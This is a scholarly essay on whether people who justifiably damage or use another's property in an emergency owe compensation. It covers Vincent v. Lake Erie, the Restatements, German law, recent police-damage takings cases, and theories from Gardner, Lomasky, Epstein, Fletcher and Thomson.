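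Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, points out that the drafters took no position in the first *Restatement*, of 1934, on whether someone who damages property to save a third person has to pay. By 1965 they had decided that the rescuer must pay. Under the later rule, Thomson's rescuer would be liable for the freezer and the steak, even though the child gets all the benefit.

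The second *Restatement* is also more permissive than Thomson, who thought rescuers must sometimes accept an owner's refusal. Under section 263, a patient may take medicine from a pharmacist who refuses to sell it, and the comments on section 197 allow reasonable force against an owner who resists entry, even into a house.

### Christie's challenge

Christie, a law professor at Duke University, thinks that philosophers and the *Restatements'* drafters have read far too much into *Vincent*. He agrees that the shipowner should have paid, but only because the crew knowingly damaged someone else's dock to save their employer's ship, which he thinks private people have no legal privilege to do. But he thinks nobody has to pay for property destroyed to save a life unless the person who destroyed it or the person saved was at fault in creating the danger.

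Christie is right that *Vincent* did not involve a threat to life. The crew could replace the ropes safely, and the court did not dispute the testimony that the worst alternative was a muddy bank. So O'Brien's remark about the starving man was not needed to decide the case, and he cited no decision that made such a person pay.

The *Restatements'* other authorities are weak too. The drafters conceded that there was "scarcely any authority" for the rule on movable property, and Christie finds that they cited no case in which a court awarded compensation for property destroyed to save life. A 1974 Texas decision does support the *Restatements*, but the only authority the court gave was the *Restatement* itself. In that case, a driver swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle, ran onto someone's land and had to pay for $270 of damage.

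Christie argues against the rule by citing *River Wear Commissioners v. Adamson*, an 1877 House of Lords decision. He thinks the Minnesota judges overlooked it. A ship trying to reach a dock in a violent storm ran aground, and rescuers took off the crew. When the tide rose, the empty ship struck the dock and did more than £2,800 of damage. The Lords held that the shipowner was not liable, because the damage was neither wilful nor negligent.

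This case is less of a problem for *Vincent* than Christie suggests. The ship was abandoned when it struck, so nobody was choosing to damage the dock to save it. O'Brien said explicitly that the owner of a disabled ship would owe nothing in such circumstances. The English rule makes people liable for wilful damage, so it could allow liability when a crew deliberately holds a ship against a dock.

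The older decision in *Mouse's Case* (1609) bears more directly on saving life. A ferryman was taking forty-seven passengers from Gravesend to London when a storm threatened to sink the barge. One passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the barge, and the casket's owner sued. The court held that the passenger had acted lawfully and that, if the storm alone had caused the danger, everyone had to bear their own loss.

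But the casket was helping to weigh down the barge and would have been lost if the barge had sunk. The cabin owner's furniture posed no danger to the backpacker, and the blizzard didn't threaten it. Christie himself draws a similar distinction when he discusses admiralty law, under which the owners of a ship and its surviving cargo share the cost of goods thrown overboard to save them. He explains that those goods would have been lost anyway. The admiralty rule supports his position in that people whose lives are saved contribute nothing, but the owner of the lost goods still recovers most of the loss from the other property owners.

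Christie's strongest precedent is a twentieth-century English case, *Esso Petroleum v. Southport*. A tanker in difficulty discharged its oil so that it would not break up and endanger its crew. The oil fouled someone else's premises, which, unlike the casket, had been in no danger. The House of Lords accepted that nobody on the tanker's side had been negligent, and held that its owners did not have to pay for the clean-up. Christie also cites an 1881 California decision in which the court treated the need to save life and property as a possible defence for people who had cut a levee and flooded a neighbour. He has shown that the *Restatement* rule is poorly supported where lives are at stake.

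Christie also argues that the rule would make people behave badly. Suppose an airline pilot must make a forced landing, and the safest place is covered with valuable flower beds, while the vacant land nearby is cheaper but rockier. A pilot who would have to pay for the flowers might land on the rocky ground instead. The rule seems even worse to Christie when it makes a bystander pay for damage done while saving a stranger, since it discourages rescue.

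This is a good reason not to charge the pilot or the bystander, but a weaker reason to leave the gardener with the loss, because the airline, an insurer or the passengers could pay instead. The prospect of paying is also unlikely to deter people who are saving themselves, since hardly anyone would freeze to death to avoid paying for a few chairs.

Christie treats the backpacker more harshly than his rule about saving life might suggest. He distinguishes destroying property from taking and consuming it, and thinks private people have no legal privilege to consume others' property over their objections. He says a diabetic who takes another diabetic's insulin by force has to pay for it as someone who has wrongfully taken property. On that view, the law would also make the backpacker pay for the food, but the debt would not be evidence about justified infringements.

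The distinction between destroying and consuming property makes little moral sense in the cabin case. If the backpacker smashed a chair to free a trapped foot, Christie would call that destruction and require no compensation. If the backpacker burned the same chair to keep warm, Christie would call it consumption. In both cases, the owner loses a chair and the backpacker needs it to survive. Christie worries that a general privilege to take things would extend to hungry and homeless people in every city, but their need lasts for months, so a rule limited to sudden emergencies would not cover it.

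### Section 904 of the German Civil Code

Under section 904 of the German civil code, an owner may not prohibit someone from interfering with the owner's property if the interference is necessary to avoid a present danger and the threatened damage is "disproportionally great" compared with the damage to the owner (in the translation Christie quotes). The owner may then demand compensation for the loss.

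The second condition is stricter than the American requirement that the act be reasonable. Christie reports that one German commentator dismissed the idea that a person caught in the rain could seize a stranger's raincoat to protect a suede coat. The condition would also have made the muddy bank more important in *Vincent*, because if the Reynolds risked only a soft grounding, the threatened loss might not have been disproportionately greater than $500, and the dock's owners might have been entitled to send the ship away.

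Christie says it is "quite unclear" whether owners can claim compensation under section 904 when the interference saves a life. But the section's sentence about compensation contains no exception for that case. It also doesn't specify who has to pay, so read literally, it could make either the rescuer or the child's family liable for Thomson's steak.

### People who cause their own emergency

Feinberg's backpacker could not have foreseen the blizzard. A hiker who set out despite a storm warning would be in just as much danger, and section 197 as worded would still allow that hiker to enter the cabin. The privilege depends on whether entry is necessary to prevent serious harm, and the only fault the section mentions is the landowner's. This seems right, because otherwise the law would require careless people to stay outside even when they would die there.

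Sources differ on whether a hiker's carelessness affects the duty to pay. Under the *Restatement* rule, hikers must pay for the damage whether or not they were careless, though Cohan remarks that the case for payment is even stronger if the hiker was reckless. Under Christie's rule, payment depends on fault, at least when someone destroys property to save a life, so only a careless hiker would have to pay for a broken window.

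The judges in *Mouse's Case* treated who may act and who must pay as separate questions. They said that if the ferryman had overloaded the barge, a passenger could still lawfully throw the casket out, and its owner could recover from the ferryman because he had created the danger. If the ferryman had thrown the casket out himself, he would presumably have been right to do so and would still have been liable for overloading the barge.

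Cases involving reckless people are poor evidence for the compensation thesis. When a reckless hiker has to pay for a window they broke, their recklessness is enough to explain the debt, so we learn nothing about what a blameless person owes.

### Property destroyed for the public

O'Brien wrote in *Vincent* that when public necessity requires taking private property, "compensation must be made". The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Lee shows in *Emergency Takings* that this protects an owner whose goods the government confiscates and uses in an emergency. But if the government destroys the same goods to deal with the emergency, American courts have mostly held that it owes nothing.

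Many of the older cases come from fires. In December 1835 a fire broke out near Wall Street in New York on a night so cold that the hydrants froze. Firefighters contained it only after the mayor ordered the demolition of several warehouses. A state law compensated the owners of the buildings but not the people whose goods were inside, who brought a long series of lawsuits. Christie also gives examples from disease and war. Virginia did not have to pay for cedar trees it destroyed to protect apple trees, and the US government did not have to pay for property it destroyed in the Philippines during the Second World War to keep it from the invading Japanese.

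Lee finds the distinction puzzling, since owners lose their property whether the government uses or destroys it. He thinks courts have confused two kinds of necessity. "Destruction necessity" means someone has to destroy the property, which can make it permissible to do so without the owner's consent. "Noncompensation necessity" concerns whether the government can pay the owner afterwards. A city may have to blow up a warehouse and still have enough money to compensate the owner.

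Lee also rejects the assumption that compensation always serves to put right a wrong. Because it can have other roles, showing that the mayor acted properly is not enough to defeat the merchants' claim. When an emergency severely limits what a government can pay, Lee argues that the owner is still entitled to partial compensation, although courts usually consider only full payment or none.

Lee's distinction undermines the usual argument that a government owes nothing because it had to act. The same argument would have excused the backpacker, who also had no choice. The second *Restatement* accepts the rule of public necessity as law but, as Lee notes, describes the moral obligation to compensate the owner as "obviously very great".

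### Homes and shops wrecked by police

The rule now matters most to people whose property the police damage while pursuing someone else. In July 2020 a fugitive who had kidnapped a fifteen-year-old girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, and the police wrecked the house. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the city did not have to pay because the damage was objectively necessary. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's case in November 2024. In *Vicki Baker v. City of McKinney, Texas*, Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the case raised an important question that had divided the appeals courts. Techdirt's *Justices* quotes her observation that Baker would undoubtedly have been entitled to compensation if the city had razed her home to build a public park.

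Two more owners lost in the appeals courts in 2025. One was Carlos Pena, who ran a print shop in Los Angeles. In 2022 an armed fugitive barricaded himself inside the shop. After a thirteen-hour standoff, police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through its walls, door, roof and windows, according to the court's summary of Bennett's opinion in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025). *9th. Circ. Backs LA In Shop Destroyed In Police Raid* (Capriel, 2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled for the city, relying on the original and historical understanding of what counts as a taking.

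Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) describes how police in South Bend, Indiana, wrongly concluded that a fugitive had used the internet at Amy Hadley's house. They fired thirty tear gas canisters into it, smashed windows and punched holes in the walls, but the fugitive had never been there. Hadley put her losses at $16,000 or more, and her insurance covered only part of them. Pena, whose insurer paid nothing, put his at about $60,000.

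In Hadley's case, the Seventh Circuit applied the rule that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation never covers property destroyed under the government's "police power," so it is irrelevant whether the destruction was necessary. The Ninth Circuit had asked whether the police action was necessary. The difference could matter in a case like hers, because under the Ninth Circuit's test an owner can at least argue that tear-gassing the wrong house was unnecessary.

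On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear either case (*Order List*, 2026). The Court does not endorse a lower court's decision by refusing to review it, so there is still no national ruling on whether the Constitution requires payment. Sotomayor, again joined by Gorsuch, called the matter an "open question" that would benefit from further consideration in the lower courts.

In *Brief in Opposition to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the city's lawyers, Feldstein Soto, Mills and colleagues (2026), had told the Court that all the federal appeals courts agree that reasonable police damage of this sort is not a taking. Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* described the lower courts as fractured. Both descriptions are partly right, because the courts have mostly reached the same result for different reasons. For now, owners like Hadley and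 Pena usually have to rely on insurance, a local statute or the city's goodwill.

Lee's test suggests that most of them should get full compensation, since a city that can run a police force can normally afford $60,000. *Public Benefit Private Burden* (2026), by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents Pena, similarly found that governments often refuse to pay for police damage that they could easily afford. The institute is campaigning for these owners, but a city that disagrees with the finding could respond by publishing the figures.

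### From a legal debt to a moral one

The law gives some support to Feinberg's intuition that a person can act properly and still owe money. O'Brien and the drafters of section 904 were not trying to defend a theory of rights, yet they separated whether someone may use another's property from who should bear the cost. But the American authorities are less independent of one another than they look. The Texas court relied on the *Restatement*, whose drafters relied on *Vincent*, in which O'Brien offered the starving man as an example he expected readers to accept.

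Legal practice is even less help in deciding whether the debt comes from an infringed right. Under *Ploof* and section 904, the owner has no legal right to keep the stranger out during the emergency, but may have a legal right to payment afterwards. Specificationists can use this arrangement to explain the cabin case, but Thomson's supporters need not accept it as a description of the owner's moral rights. According to Christie, the *Restatements'* drafters recognised a privilege to use other people's goods because they wanted to stop owners from defending those goods by force. The law can sensibly aim to prevent fights in an emergency even if the owner's moral right survives. For the same reason, the rival theories that lawyers and philosophers have built on *Vincent* need support from outside the judgment.

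A court's refusal to order payment also doesn't show that nobody owes anything. In 1964 the House of Lords held that the British government owed compensation for property destroyed in wartime to keep it from the enemy, and the next year Parliament passed a law cancelling the debt. If the government had a moral obligation to those owners, it is hard to see how a vote could have ended it. The judges who rejected Hadley's and Pena's claims were interpreting a clause of the Constitution, and a city could morally owe Hadley and Pena money even if that clause doesn't require it to pay.

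Courts also can't order everything that a person might morally owe. Christie thinks that people who destroy property to save a life have some moral obligations to its owner, but he doubts that they always owe the replacement cost. A penniless survivor might owe only thanks, and a rich owner might find an offer of money insulting. He suggests that survivors may also have an obligation to be equally generous when someone else needs to destroy their property. No court could have ordered the owner of the Reynolds to do that.

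## What explains a debt when nobody did wrong

Loren Lomasky compares the backpacker to a meteor in a chapter of *Compensatory Justice* (1991), edited by John Chapman. If a meteor had wrecked the cabin, nobody would have owed its owner compensation. The backpacker seems no more open to criticism than the meteor, so it is hard to see why the backpacker should have to pay.

Philosophers and lawyers have offered five main explanations. All of them can account for the debt in Feinberg's original story, because there the same person breaks in, does the damage and gets the benefit, and the benefit is worth far more than the furniture. They disagree once those facts change, as in these three variants:

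- The backpacker burns the furniture but freezes to death anyway, leaving $10,000 to a cousin.
- A passer-by finds a hiker unconscious in the snow, breaks into the cabin and burns the furniture to keep the hiker alive.
- The backpacker breaks in to escape what looks like a deadly storm. It blows over within an hour, so the shelter turns out to have been worth only $500 in comfort. Meanwhile the backpacker's carefully tended fire spreads through a hidden fault in the chimney and does $50,000 of damage.

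The storm in the last variant has to look deadly, because someone who knowingly did $50,000 of damage for an hour's comfort would have no justification and would owe the money as a wrongdoer. Since the storm does look deadly, the backpacker acted permissibly on the evidence reasonably available at the time, and the damage is what Steel (2025), in *Liability and Fault in Reasonableness and Risk*, calls "evidence-relative permissible harm".

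### Doing the next best thing

Perhaps the backpacker's reasons for leaving the furniture alone still apply after the storm. *What is Tort Law For?* (Gardner 2011) develops this idea from an example by the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. A parent promises to take the children to the beach today, but a student gets into serious trouble and only the parent can help. The parent is justified in breaking the promise, but now has to take the children at the next suitable opportunity, even though the parent never made a second promise.

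This can't be the original obligation, which was to go today. Gardner argues that people either perform an obligation or don't, but can partly satisfy the reasons behind it. One reason for going today was to avoid disappointing the children, and going tomorrow will at least limit their disappointment. Similarly, a bus passenger who should have paid in advance can't do so after the journey. But one reason for the obligation was that the company should get paid for its services, and the passenger can still send the money.

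Once it is too late to perform the original obligation, the reasons for it are still reasons to do the next best thing. If nothing outweighs them, they create a new obligation to do that. Gardner calls this the continuity thesis and describes the new obligation as a "rational echo" of the old one.

The thesis fits the cabin case well. During the storm, the backpacker's survival outweighs the reasons for leaving the furniture alone. Once the backpacker is safe, little weighs against those reasons. The backpacker can't undo the burning but can replace the chairs, so the justification for breaking in doesn't extend to refusing to pay. The thesis also explains the regret that Feinberg expected. Payment doesn't satisfy all the original reasons, and Gardner thinks that the unsatisfied ones can make regret rational even if regretting does no good.

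Steel discusses an objection that he associates with Oberdiek. If morality permitted the damage, there was no duty, all things considered, to avoid it, so how could there be a duty to undo it? Gardner can answer that a reason can still exist when a stronger one outweighs it. *Compensation and Continuity* (2020) distinguishes and defends three versions of the view, on which the duty, the right or the reasons continue. The version about reasons has the easiest answer to Oberdiek, since it doesn't require the original duty to have been decisive.

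Gardner has a harder time explaining why the backpacker in particular has to pay. If the reason is that the owner should have chairs, it applies to everyone, and would still apply if a meteor had destroyed them. If the reason is that the backpacker should not destroy the chairs, buying new ones comes too late to satisfy it. Gardner needs a reason that concerns the backpacker and that payment can still satisfy, perhaps that the owner should not end up worse off because of what the backpacker did. That reason is plausible, but it is nearly the same as the debt he wanted to explain.

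The thesis also seems harsh when someone infringes a claim by accident. In Spafford's example of the email sent by a computer glitch, the recipient would have to compensate for the whole loss, however large, unless something outweighed the reasons to do so.

Jules Coleman's theory of corrective justice begins with the loss. In one of his examples, as Christie describes it, a diabetic called Hal loses his insulin in an accident and enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out. He checks that she will have enough for her own daily dose and takes what he needs. Coleman thinks Hal infringes Carla's rights but would violate them only if he failed to compensate her.

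In earlier work, Coleman held that corrective justice determines which losses somebody ought to make good but not who should do it. Carla's compensation could therefore come from a social insurance fund instead of from Hal. Lomasky objects that this makes it hard to see why wrongful losses deserve special attention, since Carla would be just as short of insulin if a meteor had destroyed it. Coleman later adopted what he called a "mixed" conception, under which Hal himself has the duty to repair Carla's loss. According to Gardner, this conception still focuses on the loss but includes part of the rival view that corrective justice concerns the relationship between the two people.

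### Giving back a benefit

A different explanation is that the backpacker gained at the owner's expense. Lawyers call the return of such a gain restitution. If a bank pays money into the wrong account, the account holder does nothing wrong by receiving it but still has to give it back. Gardner notes that the law of unjust enrichment can require a transfer to be corrected even if the transfer wasn't wrongful. The only wrong may be the failure to correct it. Restitution is therefore an attractive model for the cabin case, because it doesn't require finding fault with the break-in.

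The legal philosopher Dennis Klimchuk applies this model to *Vincent* in *Necessity and Restitution* (2002), and Ernest Weinrib took a similar approach in earlier work. The model works best for things that are consumed, such as the food the backpacker eats or the insulin Hal uses. The owner loses a week's groceries and the backpacker eats them, so the loss and the gain are about the same size.

The broken window is harder to explain this way, because nobody gained a window. The backpacker gained entry, but its value is unclear. If it is the value of staying alive, the backpacker might owe everything they have. If it is the price of three nights' lodging, the payment might not cover the repairs. A defender could say that the benefit was the use of the cabin, and its proper price includes any damage. But then the owner's loss determines the price, and the benefit explains only why there is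 a debt.

Gregory Keating, a legal theorist whose work Steel examines, accepts something like this division. Keating thinks fairness requires people's burdens to be in proportion to their benefits, so it would be unfair for the shipowner in *Vincent* to save the ship by damaging the dock and leave the dock's owner to pay for the damage.

Steel supports this by pointing out that many people think we owe strangers some help when their lives or fundamental interests are in imminent danger and helping requires only a small sacrifice. If the dock's owner had received nothing, the law would have required the owner to make a much larger sacrifice, and only to save someone else's commercial property.

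### Treating the cabin as your own

Richard Epstein, in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), asked what would have happened in *Vincent* if the shipping company had also owned the dock. The company would have weighed the likely damage to the ship against the likely damage to the dock, saved the ship and paid for the dock's repairs. Epstein saw no reason why it should avoid that cost just because someone else owned the dock. On this view, compensation makes people treat damage to others' property as they would treat damage to their own.

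This explains why the crew's good judgment didn't settle who should pay. An owner who sensibly sacrifices a dock to save a ship still has a broken dock. Likewise, if the backpacker had owned the cabin, burning the chairs would have been an excellent decision, but the backpacker would still have had to buy new ones.

But the test also applies to losses for which nobody owes anything. If the new baker across the road had also owned the old bakery, they would have borne the loss of its customers. Yet a competitor doesn't have to compensate the old baker. Epstein avoids this result by limiting liability to particular ways of causing harm, such as applying force to someone or creating a dangerous condition. That restriction may be sensible, but it doesn't come from imagining a single owner. It excludes the old baker's loss in much the same way as claiming that the old baker had no right to the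 customers.

The legal scholar George Fletcher proposed a different limit in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that people should pay for harm when the risk that caused it was greater than, or different in kind from, the risks their victims impose on them. Two ordinary motorists endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for an accident that was neither's fault. A pilot whose plane falls on a house does owe its occupants, because they posed no such danger to the pilot. Fletcher thought *Vincent* belonged with such cases, because the dock posed no comparable danger to the ship.

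The cabin's owner likewise poses no threat to the backpacker. But suppose everyone in a mountain community owns a cabin, hikes in winter and occasionally has to break into a neighbour's cabin. They all impose the same risk on one another, so Fletcher's principle gives no ground for compensation. Perhaps they would agree to each bear their own losses, as friends sometimes do. Without such an agreement, most owners would expect the person who burned their chairs to replace them.

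Fletcher also thought that compulsion could excuse people from liability. If the threat of freezing counts as compulsion, the backpacker might owe nothing, while a passer-by who calmly broke in to save a stranger would have to pay. It would be odd to charge only the person who acted for someone else.

### Two people with lives to lead

Lomasky explains the purpose of rights by describing people as "project pursuers", each with long-term ends that give shape and meaning to their life. Each person has much more reason to care about their own projects than other people do. Because everyone needs some freedom from interference, each person has reason to respect others' rights in return for the same treatment. But this reason no longer holds when respecting another person's rights would leave someone unable to live a decent life. The backpacker therefore has no adequate reason to stay outside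 and die.

When the storm ends, both people again have reason to respect each other's rights, and somebody has to bear the loss. The backpacker can say that the break-in was blameless. The owner can reply that he is blameless too, and that the backpacker broke in for the backpacker's own reasons, which advanced the backpacker's projects and set back the owner's.

Lomasky breaks the tie with the principle that people should provide for their own needs when either they or others could do so. The backpacker has good reason to regard a few chairs as a "splendid bargain" for survival, and so should pay for them. Payment puts the backpacker and the owner back on terms that both can accept, as people who have their own lives to lead and are entitled to each other's restraint.

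This is also Lomasky's answer to Montague, who found it implausible that a vandal and an innocent backpacker should both owe compensation. Montague asks only who acted wrongly, but Lomasky thinks we should also ask whose purposes the damage served. The vandal may also deserve punishment, while the backpacker doesn't.

Lomasky tests how much the backpacker must give up to respect the owner's rights. Suppose Rachel's Rescue Service runs a hostel next to the empty cabin. It charges about ten times what the backpacker would owe for damaging the cabin, but the backpacker can afford it. Lomasky says the backpacker must use the hostel. But if Rachel demands 80 per cent of the backpacker's assets and future earnings, he thinks the backpacker is probably permitted to break into the cabin.

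His theory works best when people damage property to protect their own lives. It is less clear how it applies to rescuers, who may have little personal stake in a stranger's survival. His claims about rights are also in tension. He agrees with Feinberg that the backpacker infringes the owner's rights, but he also says that people have no reason to respect such rights in emergencies. If the backpacker has no reason to respect the owner's right during the storm, it is hard to see what the backpacker infringes.

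### A price instead of a veto

In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described two ways the law can protect what people own. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing has to buy it at a price the owner accepts, so the owner can refuse to sell. Under a liability rule, someone may take or damage the thing without the owner's agreement but has to pay a price set by someone else, usually a court.

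Necessity seems to switch the case from the first rule to the second. Normally the cabin's owner can refuse any offer. In a blizzard, the owner may be impossible to reach, or may have the only shelter and be able to demand a fortune for it. The law removes the owner's veto but requires the backpacker to pay for the damage. This explains why the backpacker gets both the permission and the debt. The explanation fits *Vincent* particularly well, since both sides were businesses and repairs had a market price.

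Lomasky's stories show that paying a price isn't always enough. If the backpacker avoids Rachel's reasonably priced hostel, breaks into the cabin and pays its owner triple damages, Lomasky thinks the owner is still wronged, even if the money leaves the owner better off. In another story, a thrill-seeker heads into the mountains whenever a blizzard is coming. He has broken into forty-three cabins and always pays generously. Lomasky says he may not enter another cabin, even in mortal danger. That seems too harsh, since it would require the man to freeze, but the latest owner would have reason to be angry however much the man paid.

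A defender of the liability rule can answer that the price replaces the veto only in real emergencies that the backpacker didn't seek out. That handles both stories, but Calabresi and Melamed's scheme only describes how the law can protect an entitlement once it has decided who has it. The law could instead have given people in danger a right to use cabins for nothing, much as the court in *Mouse's Case* let a passenger throw another's casket overboard without paying for it. Something other than the scheme therefore has to explain why the owner should be paid at all.

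One possible explanation is that the owner would have agreed to let the backpacker in for payment. If the backpacker had telephoned and offered a reasonable sum, hardly any owner would have refused. Lomasky rejects this explanation because the backpacker may enter even if a sign on the door forbids it in every emergency, including nuclear holocaust. Also, being certain that someone would accept an offer doesn't entitle you to act as though they had. You might gladly take $10,000 to let me paint a moustache on your portrait of Kant, but I can't just deposit the money and start painting without your agreement.

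Steel's *Private Right and Public Right* discusses Weinrib's more recent theory, which explains the debt by what a legal system has to do. Considered apart from any legal system, a property right would let the owner exclude everyone. A legal system has to fit everyone's rights together, so it lets an endangered person use the property, but it requires payment because free use would limit the owner's right more than necessary.

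Steel doubts that the permission comes from the legal system. If someone has to stand on your dock for a moment to survive, pushing them off would be wrong even if the law allowed it. He also thinks Weinrib hasn't explained why the duty to pay should be exceptional. One might equally argue that careful drivers should compensate everyone they innocently injure, in return for being allowed to drive.

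Steel's own explanation is that innocent people don't generally have to bear harm to what is theirs for another person's benefit, except perhaps under a duty of easy rescue. This gives the moral reason missing from Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, and it fits Steel's view that compensation is fair payment for an exceptional permission.

Steel adds that the permission itself can depend on payment when only property is at stake. A dock owner who knew for certain that a shipowner could never pay for the damage could justifiably turn the ship away. Steel thinks the position is plausibly different when someone's life is in danger. So *Vincent* looks more like a compulsory sale than the cabin case does, since even a penniless backpacker may enter the cabin.

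### The three variants

The table lists the verdicts each explanation most naturally supports. Epstein and Fletcher have separate rows because they place different limits on the idea that people should bear the costs of their choices.

| Explanation | Backpacker dies | Passer-by saves hiker | $50,000 damage, $500 benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity (Gardner) | Estate owes full cost | Passer-by owes | $50,000, unless other reasons outweigh it |
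| Restitution (Klimchuk) | Nothing, or the value of the shelter | Hiker owes | $500 |
| Single owner (Epstein) | Estate owes full cost | Passer-by owes | $50,000 |
| Reciprocity of risk (Fletcher) | Full cost, unless compulsion excuses | Passer-by owes | $50,000, unless compulsion excuses |
| Projects (Lomasky) | Probably full cost | Probably hiker | Unclear |
| Liability rule (Calabresi and Melamed) | Estate owes full cost | Passer-by owes, but the law could charge the hiker | $50,000 |

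The backpacker's death is a problem for restitution. If the backpacker gained nothing, there is nothing to give back, so the cousin inherits the whole $10,000 and the owner pays to replace the chairs. But the owner has lost just as much as if the backpacker had survived, and the cousin has no obvious claim to avoid paying. Restitution theorists could count the chance of survival as a benefit, or say that the backpacker owes for using the cabin even if it didn't help, as a hotel guest who sleeps badly still owes for the room. These replies help, but they make the debt depend on what the backpacker took rather than on whether the backpacker ended up better off.

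Lomasky's theory is less definite here. The dead backpacker can't return to a relationship of mutual restraint with the owner. Still, the backpacker burned the chairs to try to save their own life and had every reason to accept the cost of the attempt, which seems enough to justify charging the estate.

When the passer-by rescues the hiker, the explanations differ on who owes the compensation. For Gardner, Epstein and Fletcher, it is the passer-by, who did the damage. Under restitution, it is the hiker, who is alive because of the damage, even though the hiker was unconscious and infringed nobody's rights. Lomasky's argument gives some support to each answer, because the costs come from the passer-by's actions but serve the hiker's interest in living. His principle that people should provide for their own needs favours charging the hiker.

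In *Compensating beneficiaries*, Eggert argues that the duty to compensate for a permissible infringement need not fall on the infringer. That seems right here, since the passer-by has already gone to some trouble for a stranger, and Christie's worry about discouraging rescuers applies. Steel suggests that the law might protect both rescuer and owner by giving altruistic rescuers immunity from lawsuits if the state compensates the owners. But if the hiker is penniless and there is no such scheme, restitution gives the owner no claim against anyone who can pay, while the continuity thesis gives the owner a claim against the passer-by.

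The accounts differ most over the $50,000 fire. Under restitution, the backpacker owes $500 and the owner bears the other $49,500, although the owner gained nothing and took no part in the decision. Under the single-owner test, the backpacker owes everything, because someone whose own chimney failed would have to bear the whole loss. Keating's principle is harder to apply. The backpacker got the benefit, which suggests that the backpacker should pay, but a $50,000 burden is hardly in proportion to a $500 benefit.

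Lomasky can't call this a splendid bargain, at least in hindsight. The backpacker had good reason to accept the risk when the storm looked deadly, but a $50,000 bill might ruin them. If a person needn't accept Rachel's ruinous terms to respect the owner's rights, perhaps they needn't ruin themselves to repair an infringement either. Gardner's view allows for this, since he says other reasons may defeat the reason to pay. The liability rule has a different problem, because a price normally helps people decide whether something is worth taking, and the backpacker couldn't have known this price until the chimney failed.

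### Which explanations need an infringed right

On Coleman's later theory, Carla's loss counts as wrongful only if Hal has infringed her right. The continuity thesis also seems to need an infringed right. If the owner's right had lapsed in the blizzard, the backpacker would have had no unperformed duty from which a duty to pay could follow.

But Gardner also recognises transactions that are wrongful only if nobody corrects them. Correction can satisfy enough of the reasons against such a transaction to prevent it from being a wrong in the first place. A specificationist could treat the cabin case as one of these transactions. That view would be close to the stay-out-or-pay reading of rights, and to *Explaining Compensatory Duties* (2010), which derives the debt from a duty not to harm or else to compensate.

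The other explanations do not require an infringed right, although they all assume that the furniture belonged to the owner. Restitution is owed to the person at whose expense the backpacker gained. Epstein's test involves imagining a change of ownership, which would be pointless if ownership did not affect who bears the loss. Fletcher's account requires that people have some entitlement to security from unequal risks. Under a liability rule, the backpacker has to know whom to pay. None of these explanations requires the owner to have had a right, during the blizzard, that the backpacker stay outside. Lomasky says that the owner had such a right, but his argument for payment depends mainly on whose purposes the damage served.

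This weakens Thomson's inference from the debt to an infringed right. If the law charges whoever does the damage, a liability rule gives much the same verdicts as the continuity thesis in all three variants, and Steel's idea of fair payment could justify that rule without assuming that a right was infringed. The two accounts differ more about whether the backpacker has reason for regret after paying. Someone who has paid a fair price for a permission has no particular reason to regret using it, just as a hotel guest has no particular reason to regret staying. If Feinberg is right that the backpacker should still express regret to the owner, then of the two accounts, only the continuity thesis explains why.

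## How the cost should be divided

Most people who think the backpacker owes something assume it is the full cost of the damage. Thomson seems to have assumed the same about the rescuer in her 1976 lecture. A year later, in her paper about the locked box, she wrote that "it is sometimes said" that such rescuers must compensate the owner. She cited her own lecture for this in a footnote and said it was not a good way to put the point. She had come to think the rescuers might owe only part of the cost.

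### Fair shares

Thomson mentions kind-hearted students who doubted that the rescuers should pay at all, since they broke open the box to save a child. She answers that the idea of sharing burdens fairly "cuts both ways". The rescuers may not make the owner bear the whole burden of meeting the child's need, but they don't have to bear all of it themselves. They have to pay the owner only enough that the owner and each rescuer bear equal shares.

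Suppose the box and the drug cost $900 to replace and there are two rescuers. The owner and the two rescuers should each bear $300, so the rescuers give the owner $600 in total. If the rescuers had to cover the whole loss, each would pay $450 and the owner would bear nothing. Thomson avoided the word "compensation" because she thought the payment was meant to reduce the owner's loss to the same level as everyone else's.

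The idea comes from an earlier example in the same paper, about an imaginary state with eleven citizens. One of them will die without a drug. Eight of the others could just provide enough of it, leaving themselves barely enough, while the other two have plenty and refuse to give any. Thomson thinks it would be unfair to leave the burden to the eight. The citizens can meet the need without anyone giving up much, so it would be indecent for them not to. Meeting it is therefore a project for all of them, and they should share the burden.

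But if saving a child is everyone's project, the cost should arguably be shared by everyone, not just by the owner of the locked box and the people who broke it open. In a town of 900 people, an equal division of $900 in damage would leave the owner bearing $1 and receiving $899. If only the owner and the rescuers share the cost, anyone who saw the child and walked on owes nothing, and the owner's compensation depends on how many people helped. A single rescuer would owe the owner $450, while nine rescuers would owe $810 between them for the same damage.

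The argument also weakens the link between the payment and the owner's rights. Suppose the two rescuers had used $900 worth of their own supply and never opened the owner's box. If all three should share the cost equally, the owner owes the rescuers $300, although he has infringed nobody's rights. So a duty to pay a fair share doesn't show that the payer has infringed a right. Yet earlier in the paper, Thomson treats the rescuers' duty to pay as evidence that they infringed one. She could say that the infringement creates the debt and fairness only sets the amount, but then she would need a separate account of how an infringement creates a debt.

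### Whose child it was

In 1990 Thomson argued that how the cost is divided depends on whose need the infringement served. If a man ruins his neighbour's plantings while driving his own child to hospital, he should normally pay for all the damage.

If the child is someone else's, the neighbour should probably contribute. Thomson gives no formula, but an equal split would cost each of them $450.

This is compatible with what she said in 1977, because the child in the drug case wasn't the rescuers' own. But the reason she gave then doesn't explain the difference. If a community should share the cost of saving a child because it can do so cheaply, it should also share the cost when the driver is the child's father.

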